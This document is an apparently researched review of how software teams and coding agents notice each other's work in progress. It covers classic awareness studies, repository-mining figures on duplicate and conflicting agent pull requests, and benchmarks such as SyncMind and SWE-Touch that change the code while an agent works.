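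Heath and Luff argued that staff could interpret each other's cues only because they knew the "natural history of the day", meaning the problems and timetable changes so far, so even a complete recording might not have been enough to interpret them. They also warned that giving each person a separate display would reduce awareness, since colleagues can learn little from seeing someone glance at a private screen. They suggested an electronic timetable that staff could still mark with a pen, so that everyone using it would receive each change at once. The research explains in detail how a small staff coordinated, but it does not measure how often staff missed a cue.

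### Finding out who has the file

Developers cannot follow a colleague's programming by listening to it. Rebecca Grinter's *Supporting Articulation Work Using Software Configuration Management Systems* (1996) studies what they do instead at two software companies. It uses the sociologist Anselm Strauss's term "articulation work" for all the coordinating and negotiating that people must do to get the main job done. Grinter spent three and a half months in 1994 at one company, whose development group grew from 14 to 18 people, and held about 100 interviews there, most of them informal. She also interviewed staff at the other company, which had about 700 developers.

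Both companies used a system that stored every version of the code. To change a module (a unit of code), a developer first had to check it out, and everyone on the project could then see her name and the words "checked out" on the module's timeline. Developers looked at the timeline before starting. If someone else had the latest version, they often asked that person to include their change, or worked on something else. When the change was too complex to hand over and too urgent to postpone, they checked out a parallel version, and whoever finished last had to merge the two.

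Checking out was required for editing, so nobody had to remember to announce anything. The smaller company's system also blocked changes to a module unless a problem report, similar to a ticket, existed for them. The managers who assigned these reports met only every couple of days, so developers used administrator privileges to create reports and assign them to themselves. In the export example, the colleague could start a branch on her laptop without any such step, so the ticket still looked free an hour later.

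The records were not entirely reliable, though. Developers under time pressure occasionally edited a module marked "checked in", which their colleagues assumed would not change. Some also felt pressure to sacrifice quality and finish first so that the other developer would have to do the merge.

When two people had changed the same lines or the same algorithm, the system stored both versions but not the reasons for them. The two usually sat down at one terminal, explained which problem each had been solving, and chose the lines together. When they skipped this conversation, the merged module was often wrong. At the larger company, people working on a critical part of the product did not always know that other teams, often in different buildings, depended on it. Problems continued despite committees set up to coordinate such changes.

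The developers at Grinter's main site were unusually expert because the site made the version system they used. Ko, DeLine and Venolia (2007) found the same need among Microsoft developers with more ordinary tools. For *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams*, they watched 17 developers at work and recorded each question the developers tried to answer. Fifteen of the 17 asked "What have my coworkers been doing?", more than asked any other question. The developers found out from emails announcing code changes, from short meetings and by stopping at each other's offices.

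In a separate survey, other Microsoft developers rated this information as relatively unimportant. Ko and colleagues suggest that people may get it so often and so easily that they don't think about it. If so, a team could easily leave it out when deciding what its agent should have access to. The observers could also have missed the subtlest checks, such as a glance at a colleague's status in the messaging program. Reasons for design decisions were harder to find. One developer complained that the team reached agreement in long meetings, but that the reasons were "what never gets written in the spec".

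### Palantír: showing unfinished changes

By the 2000s, most version control systems let several people edit separate copies of the same file, and people typically discovered a conflict only when the second person tried to submit. Palantír, an add-on to the Eclipse code editor, shows colleagues' edits while they are still in progress. It distinguishes direct conflicts, where two people change the same file, from indirect ones, which are semantic conflicts where a change in one file affects somebody's simultaneous work in another.

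A blue triangle beside a file's name means that a colleague is changing it, and a larger triangle means a larger change. A red triangle marks an indirect conflict, and selecting the file shows the details. In one illustration, Pete has started to call a piece of code that Ellen has deleted. He sees a small red bomb if she has already submitted the deletion, or a yellow bomb if it exists only in her own copy, in which case he can talk to her before she submits it.

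*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Workspace Awareness in Software Configuration Management Systems* (Sarma, van der Hoek and Redmiles, 2007) tested whether people notice these marks and act on them. Each participant, a computer science student, joined a nominal team of three. The researchers controlled the other two members, who answered instant messages and made conflicting changes on a fixed schedule. The team had to add a feature to a Java program of 19 classes and about 500 lines. Each participant had 12 tasks, four with a direct conflict and four with an indirect one. Some conflicts arose before the participant started the task, some during it and some afterward.

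In the first experiment, three students had Palantír and three had only the editor and version system. In the second, all eight students had Palantír, but four saw only its warnings about direct conflicts. Those four had to find indirect conflicts using diagrams of how the program's parts depended on each other. Because of a one-hour limit, the analysis covered only the first eight tasks, which included two conflicts of each kind.

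| Experiment | What participants could see | Participants | Indirect conflicts resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing about unfinished changes | 3 | 3 of 12 |
| First | Direct and indirect warnings | 3 | 10 of 12 |
| Second | Direct warnings and dependency diagrams | 4 | 3 of 8 |
| Second | Direct and indirect warnings | 4 | 8 of 8 |

Counting both kinds of conflict, the group using Palantír in the first experiment resolved 75%, while the group without it resolved 37.5%. The Palantír group also detected 70.8% of conflicts early, compared with 4% for the other group. That 4% was a single conflict, found by a student who queried the repository before every task to make sure they had the latest version. This check, which the student had to keep repeating, is the human equivalent of an agent rereading before it starts.

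The second experiment is more informative about what an agent needs. The students in the comparison group knew which files a teammate was changing and had diagrams of the dependencies, but still missed five of the eight indirect conflicts. They could not tell from where a teammate was working whether her change would break theirs. The one student who found both indirect conflicts updated before and after each task because of bad experiences submitting code without updating first. The student still had to examine the updated code carefully to see what the changes meant.

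Noticing a warning did not always lead to action either. One student in the second experiment had seen the blue marks but was "in the train of thoughts", and began watching them only after running into trouble. Most students ignored direct conflicts that arose after they had finished a task, because in such systems whoever submits second has to resolve the conflict. Those who did act asked the teammate what was happening, updated their copy, postponed the task, left a placeholder in the code or asked the teammate to do the work.

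Fourteen students are too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably, and conflicts faced by the same student are not independent. Sarma and colleagues describe their results as qualitative and planned a larger experiment. The scripted teammates were always available to answer questions, unlike real colleagues. No task tested for duplicate work, so the results concern only conflicts.

### Crystal: trying the merge in the background

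A warning that a colleague is editing a related file can turn out to be a false alarm. She may be adding a line to help her find a bug, with no intention of keeping it. Brun, Holmes and colleagues (2013), in *Early Detection of Collaboration Conflicts and Risks*, built Crystal to avoid such alarms by carrying out the merge instead of guessing at its result. By default, it checks every ten minutes whether anyone has committed new changes, meaning saved them as a recorded version in their own copy of the repository. It then works on separate copies of the project:

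1. It merges one developer's committed changes with another's.
2. If they merge as text, it builds the program.
3. If the program builds, it runs the project's tests.

Crystal combines developers' work, and an icon shows each developer whether the combination worked and, if not, which step failed. In one scenario, George and Ringo each finish a feature and pass all the tests separately, but a test fails when Crystal combines their work. They learn this before either has published anything, while they still remember what they changed. Conflicts lasted three days on average in the nine open-source projects that Brun and colleagues analysed, so there was often time for an early warning to help.

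Crystal gains its precision by waiting for a commit. Palantír can pick up a change as a colleague makes it, but Crystal has nothing to merge until the colleague decides the work is worth committing. A manager told Brun and colleagues that his remote teams did not commit often enough, even after prompting. Ten minutes is also a long time for an agent that may finish a task in less. Crystal also detects a semantic conflict only if the build or a test fails, and six of the nine projects had no substantial test suite that the researchers could run.

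Neither tool checks specifically for duplicate work. In the export example, the colleague and the agent might fix the same bug in different files. The two fixes could merge, build and pass every test, and Crystal would show a green light even though the team had done the work twice. Palantír might show that someone was editing nearby, which would at least give a reason to ask. *ConE* lists duplication among the possible results of concurrent edits to the same code, and one of the tool's warnings exposed the duplicate described earlier.

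### What it costs to stay informed

Palantír did not noticeably slow people down overall. On one task in the first experiment, however, students who received warnings took about three minutes longer on average, because the teammate's conflicting change was unfinished and they spent time discussing it. Students without warnings avoided this delay but left the conflict in the program. Nobody measured how long it would have taken to fix, since the students did not have to test the combined program at the end.

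The display also caused problems. One student missed a warning because Eclipse's own error icon covered it. Others found it confusing that Palantír marked both the file causing a conflict and the file affected by it. In *Continuous Coordination Tools and their Evaluation*, a later review of their tools, Sarma, Al-Ani and colleagues (2010) write that constant updates can overwhelm people, but infrequent ones may leave them without information they need. An agent does not tire of notices, but each one takes up space in its context.

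Making work visible also has drawbacks. Some open-source developers who saw early pictures from Ariadne, a tool that maps whose code depends on whose, said they would avoid changing certain parts of a program for fear of breaking other people's work. Interviewees also expected people to "game" the tool to look busier, especially if managers might hold inactivity against them. Records that people produce for their managers are a poor guide to who is working on what, for agents and colleagues alike.

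Asking a person directly avoids some of these problems but takes up that person's time. The developers Ko and colleagues watched often had to put off a task because the only person who knew the answer was unavailable. People in the control room could overhear what they needed without interrupting anyone, but only because they monitored each other continually.

### Which signals an agent could read

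People combine formal records with many smaller signals. Whether an agent can read one depends first on whether any software stores it.

| Signal | What a colleague may take it to mean | Could an agent read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment of a ticket | This person is responsible for it | Yes, with access to the tracker, but the field may be out of date |
| A checked-out file or published branch | Someone is changing this now | Yes, but work that exists only on a laptop is invisible |
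| A half-finished draft | The author is coming back to it | It can read the text if the draft is in a shared place, but seldom the author's intention |
| An emoji on a request, meaning "I have this" | Someone has taken it | Only if its chat tool returns reactions as well as messages, and it knows the team's custom |
| Silence | Nobody has taken it, nobody objects, or someone is too busy to reply | It can find that there is no message, but not why |
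| A glance, muttering or an overheard call | A colleague is dealing with something | No, unless someone records it, and then often without its meaning |

Assignment is the easiest of these to read, but it is also easy to trust too much. A person's name may stay on a ticket for months after they have moved on. The developers Grinter studied could rely on their records more because the system made them check out a module before editing it.

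An agent can read every word of a half-finished draft and still misjudge whether someone is working on it. Suppose a colleague writes "Exports stop after" in the design document, then leaves for a meeting where the team will settle the new limit. A teammate who knew where she was going would wait for her to finish the sentence. An agent asked to tidy the document might complete it with the old limit of 30 seconds. The time of the last edit and the author's name would help the agent recognise work in progress, but it still couldn't tell from them whether she had paused or given up.

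The emoji is a claim in miniature, and chat software usually stores who added it. The difficulty is in the meaning. On one team a pair of eyes under a bug report means "I'm on it", while on another it means "I've seen this". A written rule could settle that for an agent. (None of the studies here examined emoji reactions.)

Silence is the hardest to interpret because its meaning depends on who would normally have spoken. In the control room, a colleague who heard no call could reasonably conclude that the controller had not yet made one. The agent in the export example found no assignee and no comment on the ticket, but its colleague never posted there, so this was weak evidence that nobody was doing the work. Before an agent treats silence as permission, it needs some reason to think a person doing the work would have left a sign in the places it searched.

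### Whether agents need to work as people do

One objection is that agents don't have to coordinate like people. Controllers mutter and glance because they have no time to write each other messages, whereas an agent can post a status note in seconds. It can also reread a file before every write without the tedium the cautious student put up with. Two agents could exchange exact lists of the files they intend to change. The second Palantír experiment partly supports this objection, since automatic analysis found indirect conflicts that people using diagrams mostly missed.

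The objection is strongest for messages between agents and for anything software can already check, but much weaker for what people send to agents. The colleague who writes "taking the export bug" in chat will probably keep doing so, because it works with her human teammates. Someone has to set up the agent to read those messages or persuade her to change her habit. If the agent needs a reason she has never written down, as in Grinter's difficult merges, reading faster doesn't help and the agent has to ask her.

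People also need signals from the agent. They can't see it start work or overhear it change its plan, so unless it posts something, they have less to go on than they would with a person at the next desk. An agent can make up for this by leaving a visible note when it takes a ticket, even though its human colleagues might not bother to do the same.

### Teams that share a room or a history

Most of the people in these studies had advantages that agents lack. The Underground staff sat side by side and had seen the same events that day. The Microsoft developers could walk down a corridor to talk to each other, and the developers Grinter studied could sit together at one screen. An agent is more like an open-source volunteer in another country. Sarma and van der Hoek (2004), in *A Conflict Detected Earlier is a Conflict Resolved Easier*, point out that such developers lacked the informal coordination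 that a shared site allows. They had to rely on mailing lists, discussion groups, version systems and bug trackers, and their parallel changes still regularly interfered with each other.

The tools in these studies are also old. Grinter observed check-outs in 1994, and the Palantír students used CVS, a version control system most teams have since replaced. Pull requests and searchable chat now record more of a team's work than a mailing list did, but private branches and worktrees hide some of it. The studies are better evidence of what people need to know and how they find it out than of how often a current team that includes agents will get it wrong.

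## What repository records show about duplicate and conflicting agent work

Public code repositories on GitHub keep a dated record of proposed changes, called pull requests. Researchers can download the code, comments, and opening and closing times of thousands of pull requests and count how often something went wrong, a method called mining repositories. A program can test whether two versions merge cleanly, but people have to read the discussion to learn why a team turned a change down, which is slow. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) took about 100 person-hours of work on 326 pull requests.

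### The AIDev dataset

Most of this research uses one dataset, described in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). It has 932,791 pull requests from five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Many studies use only a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). For this subset, the dataset also includes comments, reviews, file changes and a timeline of events. Codex opened about 65% of the subset's pull requests, so figures that pool all five agents mostly describe Codex.

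AIDev also links pull requests to tickets, but the subset has only 4,923 links, so at least 85% of its pull requests have no linked ticket. For those pull requests, a researcher can't check a ticket to see whether a colleague had already claimed the work.

According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), AIDev identifies an agent's work by its bot account, by labels that agent platforms add, or by details stored with the commits. Copilot and Devin have their own bot accounts. Russo (2026) explains in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* that Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests through the account of whoever started them. If the agent leaves no other trace, its pull request looks like a person's, so the "human" groups in these studies may include some agent work.

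The pull requests in the subset date from 24 December 2024 to 30 July 2025. All the agent rates below come from that period or slightly different selections from it, so they describe products that are now well over a year old.

### Duplicates among rejected pull requests

In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) read 600 rejected pull requests from across the five agents and assigned each a main reason for rejection. Two readers labelled the first 100 independently. Their agreement on the first 50 was moderate, with a kappa of 0.55 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Kappa reached 0.91 after they discussed their differences and refined the categories.

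Duplicates were the second most common reason, with 142 cases (just under 24%). Abandonment came first with 228 (38%), and failed builds or tests came third with 99. Another 38 pull requests were no longer accessible.

That 24% is a share of rejected pull requests only. About 71% of the pull requests in the subset had been merged, so if the sample represented all the unmerged ones, duplicates would make up roughly 7% of agent pull requests. This is a loose estimate, because some unmerged pull requests were still open and the sample did not include the agents in their actual proportions.

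Ehsani and colleagues counted a pull request as a duplicate when a maintainer pointed to another one that already made the same change. This count includes deliberate replacements. For example, one maintainer closed a pull request with the words "Superseded by PR #715 which consolidates all GFQL code changes". Whoever consolidated those changes knew about the earlier work, so the duplication was not accidental. The count may also miss duplicates among the abandoned pull requests that nobody explained.

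Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, provide the closest comparison between agents and people. They sampled 109 rejected pull requests from each of the five agents and 109 from people, and classified them all the same way. The contributor or the team chose another solution instead of merging the pull request in 9.2% of the agents' rejections and 15.6% of the people's.

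Agents other than Codex also have more pull requests rejected, so the last column of this table is the product of the two columns before it.

| Who opened the pull request | Rejected, of all closed | Replaced by another solution, of rejected | Replaced, of all closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 14.2% | 9.2% | 1.3% |
| Cursor | 25.4% | 6.4% | 1.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 45.0% | 4.6% | 2.1% |
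| People | 17.4% | 15.6% | 2.7% |
| Devin | 44.5% | 9.2% | 4.1% |
| Claude Code | 28.7% | 16.5% | 4.7% |

People fall in the middle, so these figures don't suggest that agents in general lose more work this way than people do. The figures are uncertain, though, because the Copilot row is based on five replaced pull requests, and Nakashima and colleagues found no stated reason for 69% of the agents' rejections and 62% of the people's. Their category also covers more than accidental duplication.

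An earlier study of Claude Code alone found a lower rate. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, examined 567 of its pull requests from February to April 2025. Projects rejected 92 of them, including 11 (about 2% of the 567) because of an alternative solution. Nobody gave a reason for 59 of the 92 rejections.

### How often people duplicate each other

The best count of accidental duplicates predates coding agents. Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Redundancy, Context, and Preference*, examined 333,200 pull requests from 26 popular GitHub projects. They found duplicates through reviewers' comments, then removed pairs in which the later author evidently knew of the earlier pull request, for instance because they had commented on it. That left 3,619 pull requests (1.1%) in groups of duplicates. They also cite earlier research that counted partial duplication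 and found an average of 3.4%, with 51% in the worst project.

The 1.1% is not comparable to the 24%, because the 1.1% is a share of all pull requests and the 24% is a share of rejected ones. The rough 7% is not comparable either, because it includes replacements that Li, Yu and colleagues would have removed. To compare agents fairly, researchers would have to apply the same filter to all the agents' pull requests, merged and unmerged.

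In the older data, almost half the duplicates went unnoticed for more than a day, and nearly 20% for more than a week. Before anyone spotted the overlap, a typical group of duplicates had already drawn two reviewers and three comments. The redundant code was usually small, with a median of 16 changed lines, but the average was over 500.

### Conflicts with the target branch

An agent's change can also conflict with other changes to the target branch, the version of the code it is meant to be merged into. To measure this, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AGENTICFLICT*, took the AIDev pull requests that were still open or had been closed without merging. They then tried merging the latest version of each into its target branch with Git, the standard version control software. They used the branch as it stood when the pull request was closed or, if it was still open, when they collected the data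 in 2026.

They could replay 107,026 merges, and 27.67% produced a textual conflict. The rate varied by agent:

| Agent | Merges replayed | Textual conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 16,954 | 15.2% |
| Cursor | 7,196 | 19.8% |
| Devin | 8,241 | 22.9% |
| Claude Code | 779 | 25.9% |
| OpenAI Codex | 73,856 | 31.9% |

Larger pull requests also conflicted more often, up to a point. Ogenrwot and Businge sorted the pull requests into ten groups by the number of lines added and deleted. The conflict rate was about 10% in the group with a median of 2 lines and nearly 30% in the group with a median of 25. It levelled off at 32–33% for medians between 46 and 185 lines, then fell slightly. The comparison between agents doesn't adjust for pull request size or repository, so it can't show that Copilot is better than Codex at avoiding conflicts.

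The headline figure excludes all merged pull requests, because Git does not keep the conflicted state once a developer resolves a conflict and merges. The 29,609 conflicts found amount to 3.2% of all pull requests in AIDev. This is a minimum, and the true share of agent pull requests that ever conflict is unknown.

Some of the conflicts may also have arisen long after the agent finished. AIDev's data stops at the start of August 2025, so any pull request in it that was still open at the replay was at least five months old. Somebody might have rewritten the same lines in December. Such a conflict shows that the pull request was neglected, but it doesn't show that the agent misread work in progress in July.

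Teams seldom name conflicts as the reason for rejecting a pull request. In the sample that Nakashima and colleagues read, hard-to-resolve conflicts were the main reason for rejecting 0.7% of the rejected agent pull requests and 0.9% of the rejected human ones. Many replayed conflicts were probably in pull requests that had already failed for another reason, but this is hard to confirm because so many rejections went unexplained.

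Baseline rates of merge conflicts among human developers vary widely. *Predicting Merge Conflicts in Collaborative Software Development* (2019) reports conflicts in 8.12% of 267,657 merges from open-source projects. Ogenrwot and Businge cite a study of 2,731 Java projects in which nearly 20% of merges needed manual work. In several weeks of 2020, 80.4% of merges into Microsoft Edge from the main project it had branched off from conflicted, according to *Can Program Synthesis be Used to Learn Merge Conflict Resolutions?* (2021).

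None of these figures is comparable to the 27.67% for agents, because they count merges that developers completed, while the agent figure counts merges that had not taken place. Russo compared agents with people in the same repositories on several other outcomes, but left out conflicts because the replay could not be reconstructed for old human pull requests. So the data don't show that agents cause conflicts three times as often as people.

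### Pull requests open at the same time

In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) studied how often agent pull requests interfere with each other. They counted two pull requests as overlapping if both were open in the same repository at the same time. Such pairs existed in 1,129 of the 2,807 repositories (40.2%), and 79.4% of the pull requests overlapped with at least one other. Overlapping pull requests could be unrelated, so the 40.2% figure measures simultaneous activity, not duplicate work.

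Ten very busy repositories accounted for 91% of the pairs. To keep these repositories from dominating the results, Xu and colleagues took one pair from each repository they sampled and tried merging the two pull requests with each other.

| Pair | Pairs tested | Textual conflicts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same agent | 601 | 19.8% | 16.8–23.2% |
| Different agents | 115 | 41.7% | 33.1–50.9% |

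"Same agent" here means the same product, so two Codex sessions count as the same agent even if different people started them. Pairs from different products made up 0.5% of all overlapping pairs and occurred in only 122 repositories.

In 57.6% of Git's conflict reports, both pull requests had edited the same part of a file. In 26.8%, one had changed a file that the other had deleted or renamed. In another 15.1%, both had created a file with the same name but different contents. These last conflicts could be a sign of duplicate work, although unrelated tasks can also require files with the same name.

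Xu and colleagues attribute the conflicts to agents' lack of awareness of each other. This is plausible, but they had no record of what either agent had read. The higher rate for different agents could also come from people giving two products the same task to compare them, which would naturally produce conflicting changes. The 122 repositories may be unusual too. Russo used a different measure, conflict with the target branch, and found almost the same rate in repositories with several agents (30.8%) as in those with one (31.2%). This suggests that mixing products does not make every kind of conflict more common.

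People's pull requests also often overlap. In *How do Multiple Pull Requests Change the Same Code*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2018) studied 60 popular Java repositories in 2017. They looked for pull requests by different developers that changed at least one of the same lines during the same period. More than 31% of pull requests overlapped in this way in three quarters of the repositories, and more than 44% did in half of the repositories.

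These percentages are of individual pull requests, whereas Xu and colleagues counted pairs. If any two open pull requests had a 20% chance of conflicting, independent of other pairs, one open alongside five others would have a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of conflicting with at least one of them. The 19.8% rate for pairs therefore doesn't show that agents collide less than the Java developers did, since the rate for individual pull requests could be much higher.

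### Clashes with people and clashes with agents

None of these studies measures how often an agent clashes with a person, as happened in the export example. Xu and colleagues paired agents only with agents. In the other agent studies, the competing work could have come from a colleague, another agent or the person who started the first agent.

That last possibility matters because owners or members of the repository started 43.8% of the agent pull requests that Russo examined. Such a person might ask an agent for a fix, dislike the result, ask again and close the first attempt. The record would then contain two pull requests for one task, even though the person knew about both.

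AGENTICFLICT stores the last commit on each side that touched a conflicted file, so researchers could separate some of these cases by looking up who made each one. They would still mistake some agents for people, since several products work through a person's account.

### What leaves no public trace

Suppose the colleague in the export example opens her pull request at 11:00, half an hour after the agent's. A researcher going by submission times would label hers the duplicate, even though she started an hour before the agent read the ticket. If she instead sees the agent's fix and deletes her branch, the record shows one successful pull request and no duplication. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) similarly points out that an agent's abandoned duplicate never becomes a pull request, and that a race to finish a task leaves a record only of the winner.

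When both parties publish, timing can help show whether the later author could have found the other's pull request. Li, Yu and colleagues used the date of the first commit in each pull request as an approximate start, then checked whether the later author began before or after the other pull request became public. Applied to agents, this would separate some work that was visible when the agent began from work that was still private. It would not show whether the agent searched for the other pull request, or found it and went ahead anyway.

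Both replay studies also missed semantic conflicts, because they tested only whether the text merged. Building each merged program and running its tests, as Crystal does, would find some of these conflicts, but researchers would need thousands of projects that build and have good tests. Neither study covered documents, tickets or chat.

AIDev doesn't include private teams, which might have fewer duplicates because they assign every ticket, or more because they run many agents on one codebase. Some public projects are also dropping out of pull request data. Treude and Baltes point out that a project that turns pull requests off will be missing from every later sample of them. They also describe Delta, a tool that lets developers review and merge changes within their conversations with agents, without opening a pull request.

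### Newer agents

Papers from late 2026 still rely on the 2025 data. *Who Finishes the Job?* (September 2026) describes a large body of research built around AIDev. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) gathers more data by returning to 539 of AIDev's Python repositories and finding agents' pull requests by their branch names, which for Codex begin with "codex/". Repeating the merge replays on a collection like this would give more recent conflict rates, but only for projects that had adopted agents by mid-2025. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count of duplicates or conflicts for the agents of late 2026 yet.

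Overlap has probably grown since then. In June 2026, agents were opening 17 million pull requests a month, a rate at which they would take less than two days to open as many as AIDev contains. Xu and colleagues found that the share of pull requests overlapping with another rose from about 53% in repositories with fewer than six agent pull requests to about 90% in those with more than 100. Reviews may also be taking longer, which keeps pull requests open together for longer. Treude and Baltes cite data from Faros AI, which sells developer analytics, covering 22,000 developers. Between each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use, the median time in review rose by 441.5%, and merges without review rose by 31.3%. Whether newer agents also duplicate more work depends on how well they check for duplicates, which these figures do not measure.

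## Experiments in which someone changes the code while an agent works

Repository records seldom show what an agent has read, but researchers can control this in an experiment. They give the agent a programming task, change the code while the agent is working, and then run tests to see whether its result works.

### SyncMind and the outdated function

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SyncMind*, proposed a formal definition of an agent that is "out of sync" with its team. Let *S* be the true state of the code and *B* the agent's belief about it. An agent that starts work at time *i* is out of sync at a later time *k* if at least one of these holds:

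```
knowledge gap:   between i and k, someone made an update the agent does not know about
state mismatch:  B(k) ≠ S(k)
task failure:    work based on B(k) does not achieve its purpose in S(k)
```

To recover, the agent has to find the update, learn what it changed, and correct its belief until *B* matches *S* again. The first two conditions fit the agent in the export example at 10:30. The third is looser because, read literally, it also covers an agent that knows exactly what the code contains but programs badly.

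Guo and colleagues built their test cases from the histories of 21 Python projects. They took an up-to-date project and replaced one function with an older version, searching backwards until they found one that made the tests fail. In a case from Requests, a library for fetching web pages, the old function accepts two inputs, the current one accepts four, and 131 of 329 tests fail. This method produced 24,332 cases, and the experiments used 300 of them.

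Each agent received the failing test results and had 30 turns to repair the project. In one condition it could also question a simulated collaborator, a language model that had the answer. Each question or proposed solution used up $100 of an imaginary $1,000 budget.

The best of the seven models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, repaired 28.2% of cases alone and 33.7% when it could ask for help. GPT-4o's repair rate rose from 4.0% to 8.0%, and that of the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.3% to 1.3%. The agents rarely asked for help, even though their instructions encouraged them to ask at any turn. Claude asked most often, in 4.86% of its turns, or little more than one question per case. The price of a question doesn't seem to explain why the agents asked so rarely, because halving or doubling it barely changed how often they asked in the two models tested. When Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini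 the collaborator's full instructions at the outset, it repaired 86.3% of cases, compared with 5.3% when it had to ask.

These are 2024 models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Nobody changed the code while the agent worked, and failing tests showed from the start that something was wrong. The experiment therefore measures how well an agent recovers once the problem is visible, but not whether it would have noticed the change by itself.

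### How often people edit the code too

SWE-Touch, a benchmark from August 2026, changes the code while the agent is working on a task. To show that this matters in practice, *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that users made some of the code changes in 59.0% of the real sessions it analysed between developers and coding agents.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gathered the sessions from open-source developers using a tool that logs each session. The tool works out who wrote which lines when the developer commits the code, so an edit the user made an hour after the agent stopped would count towards the 59.0%. The median Claude Code turn in these sessions lasted about 20 seconds, which leaves little time to edit a file while the agent is running, so most user edits probably happen between turns. These edits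 can still mislead an agent that resumes with an old copy of the file in its context.

The developers also chose to share their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from the logging tool's own repository. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) compared SWE-chat with two other public collections and with 4,782 sessions from JetBrains code editors. The mix of requests differed visibly among the four. The comparison covered only what users wrote to the agent, so it doesn't show whether the 59.0% would hold for JetBrains users.

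### Inserting an edit that conflicts with the task

The main SWE-Touch experiment uses 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. Each task has tests that a correct fix must pass. Tan and colleagues prepared and inserted the edits in four steps:

1. **Find the code that matters.** Three models attempted each task alone while software recorded which lines they read and edited. Lines that the attempts had in common marked the critical code, with edited lines taking priority over lines the models only read.
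2. **Write a plausible mistake.** A separate agent running GPT 5.5 received the critical code, the correct fix and the tests. It wrote a small change of the kind a confident but mistaken developer might make. These edits averaged 7 lines, compared with 13 for the correct fixes.
3. **Check that the edit conflicts with the task.** The tests had to give these results:

```
edit alone:               fail
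correct fix alone:        pass
edit and correct fix:     fail
```

4. **Insert it during the work.** When the agent being tested read or changed the relevant lines, the software put the edit into the file. The text the agent had just read could therefore be stale at once. A message from a simulated user, written by GPT-4o, accompanied the edit.

The software repeated the last step up to three times per run, using the same edit each time. In the first message, the simulated user was friendly and asked the agent to build on the change. By the third, the user was insisting that the agent stop reverting or rewriting it.

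Of the 200 tasks, 150 had an edit that met all three conditions. For another 42, the correct fix no longer applied to the edited file, so nobody could test the fix and the edit together. The remaining eight had no usable edit and received only messages. In 6.4% of the scored runs, no edit reached the code. Tan and colleagues kept these runs in the results, which probably makes the measured losses slightly too small.

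### Losses from 1.3 to 16.5 points

Nine models attempted every task three times alone and three times with the conflicting edits. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. (The changes come from unrounded figures.)

| Model | Alone | With conflicting edits | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2 | 83.3 | −1.8 |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5 | 79.2 | −1.3 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5 | 62.7 | −13.8 |
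| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7 | 66.2 | −9.5 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2 | 70.3 | −4.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8 | 63.8 | −11.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7 | 68.3 | −4.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3 | 64.3 | −6.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2 | 40.7 | −16.5 |

The average loss was 7.7 points. A model's score without interference was a poor predictor of its loss. MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3.7 Max had similar scores, but M2.7 lost almost three times as much. Taking more steps didn't reliably help either. Seven of the nine models took more steps when the edits arrived, including DeepSeek, which took nearly five more and still lost 11 points.

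Tan and colleagues also tried 25 longer tasks from each of two other benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE, with two runs per condition. A correct fix for these tasks changes hundreds of lines. The software inserted three different edits, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the length of the same model's solo run. Scores fell by an average of 4.9 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 3.4 on DeepSWE.

Several models solved almost none of DeepSWE's longer tasks alone, so their scores had little room to fall. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 scored no lower on SWE-Bench Pro when the code changed as they worked, but on DeepSWE Claude fell from 56% to 46% and GPT from 64% to 56%. With 25 tasks and two runs, Claude's 10-point drop is five attempts out of 50. That is roughly one standard error if the attempts are independent, so the drop could easily be due to chance. These results don't settle whether the strongest models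 become more vulnerable as tasks get longer.

### Messages, silent edits and helpful edits

An agent might do worse because the edit damaged the code, because the user's message swayed it, or because something interrupted it. To separate these causes, Tan and colleagues ran four of the models with the message alone, the edit alone, and both. The table shows the change in points from each model's solo run.

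| Model | Message only | Silent edit only | Edit and message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | +2.5 | −4.0 | −1.5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.0 | −9.5 | −12.0 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +3.0 | −2.5 | −3.0 |

Each figure comes from a single run of the 200 tasks, so one task is worth half a point. Qwen gained 3 points from messages about an edit that didn't exist, which suggests that differences of this size are mostly noise. Only MiniMax's losses are clearly larger than that, and most of its loss occurred without any message, so for that model at least, the changed code caused most of the harm.

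Another control used a helpful edit. The generator took a small part of the correct fix, too little to solve the task, and the software inserted it once, after the agent had started changing the same code. Across seven models, the average score fell by 0.1 points, compared with 7.2 points for the same models with conflicting edits. Interruption alone therefore had almost no effect on the score.

The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the conflicting edits usually arrived three times. But MiniMax M2.7 dropped 12 points after a single conflicting edit, so repetition can't explain the whole difference.

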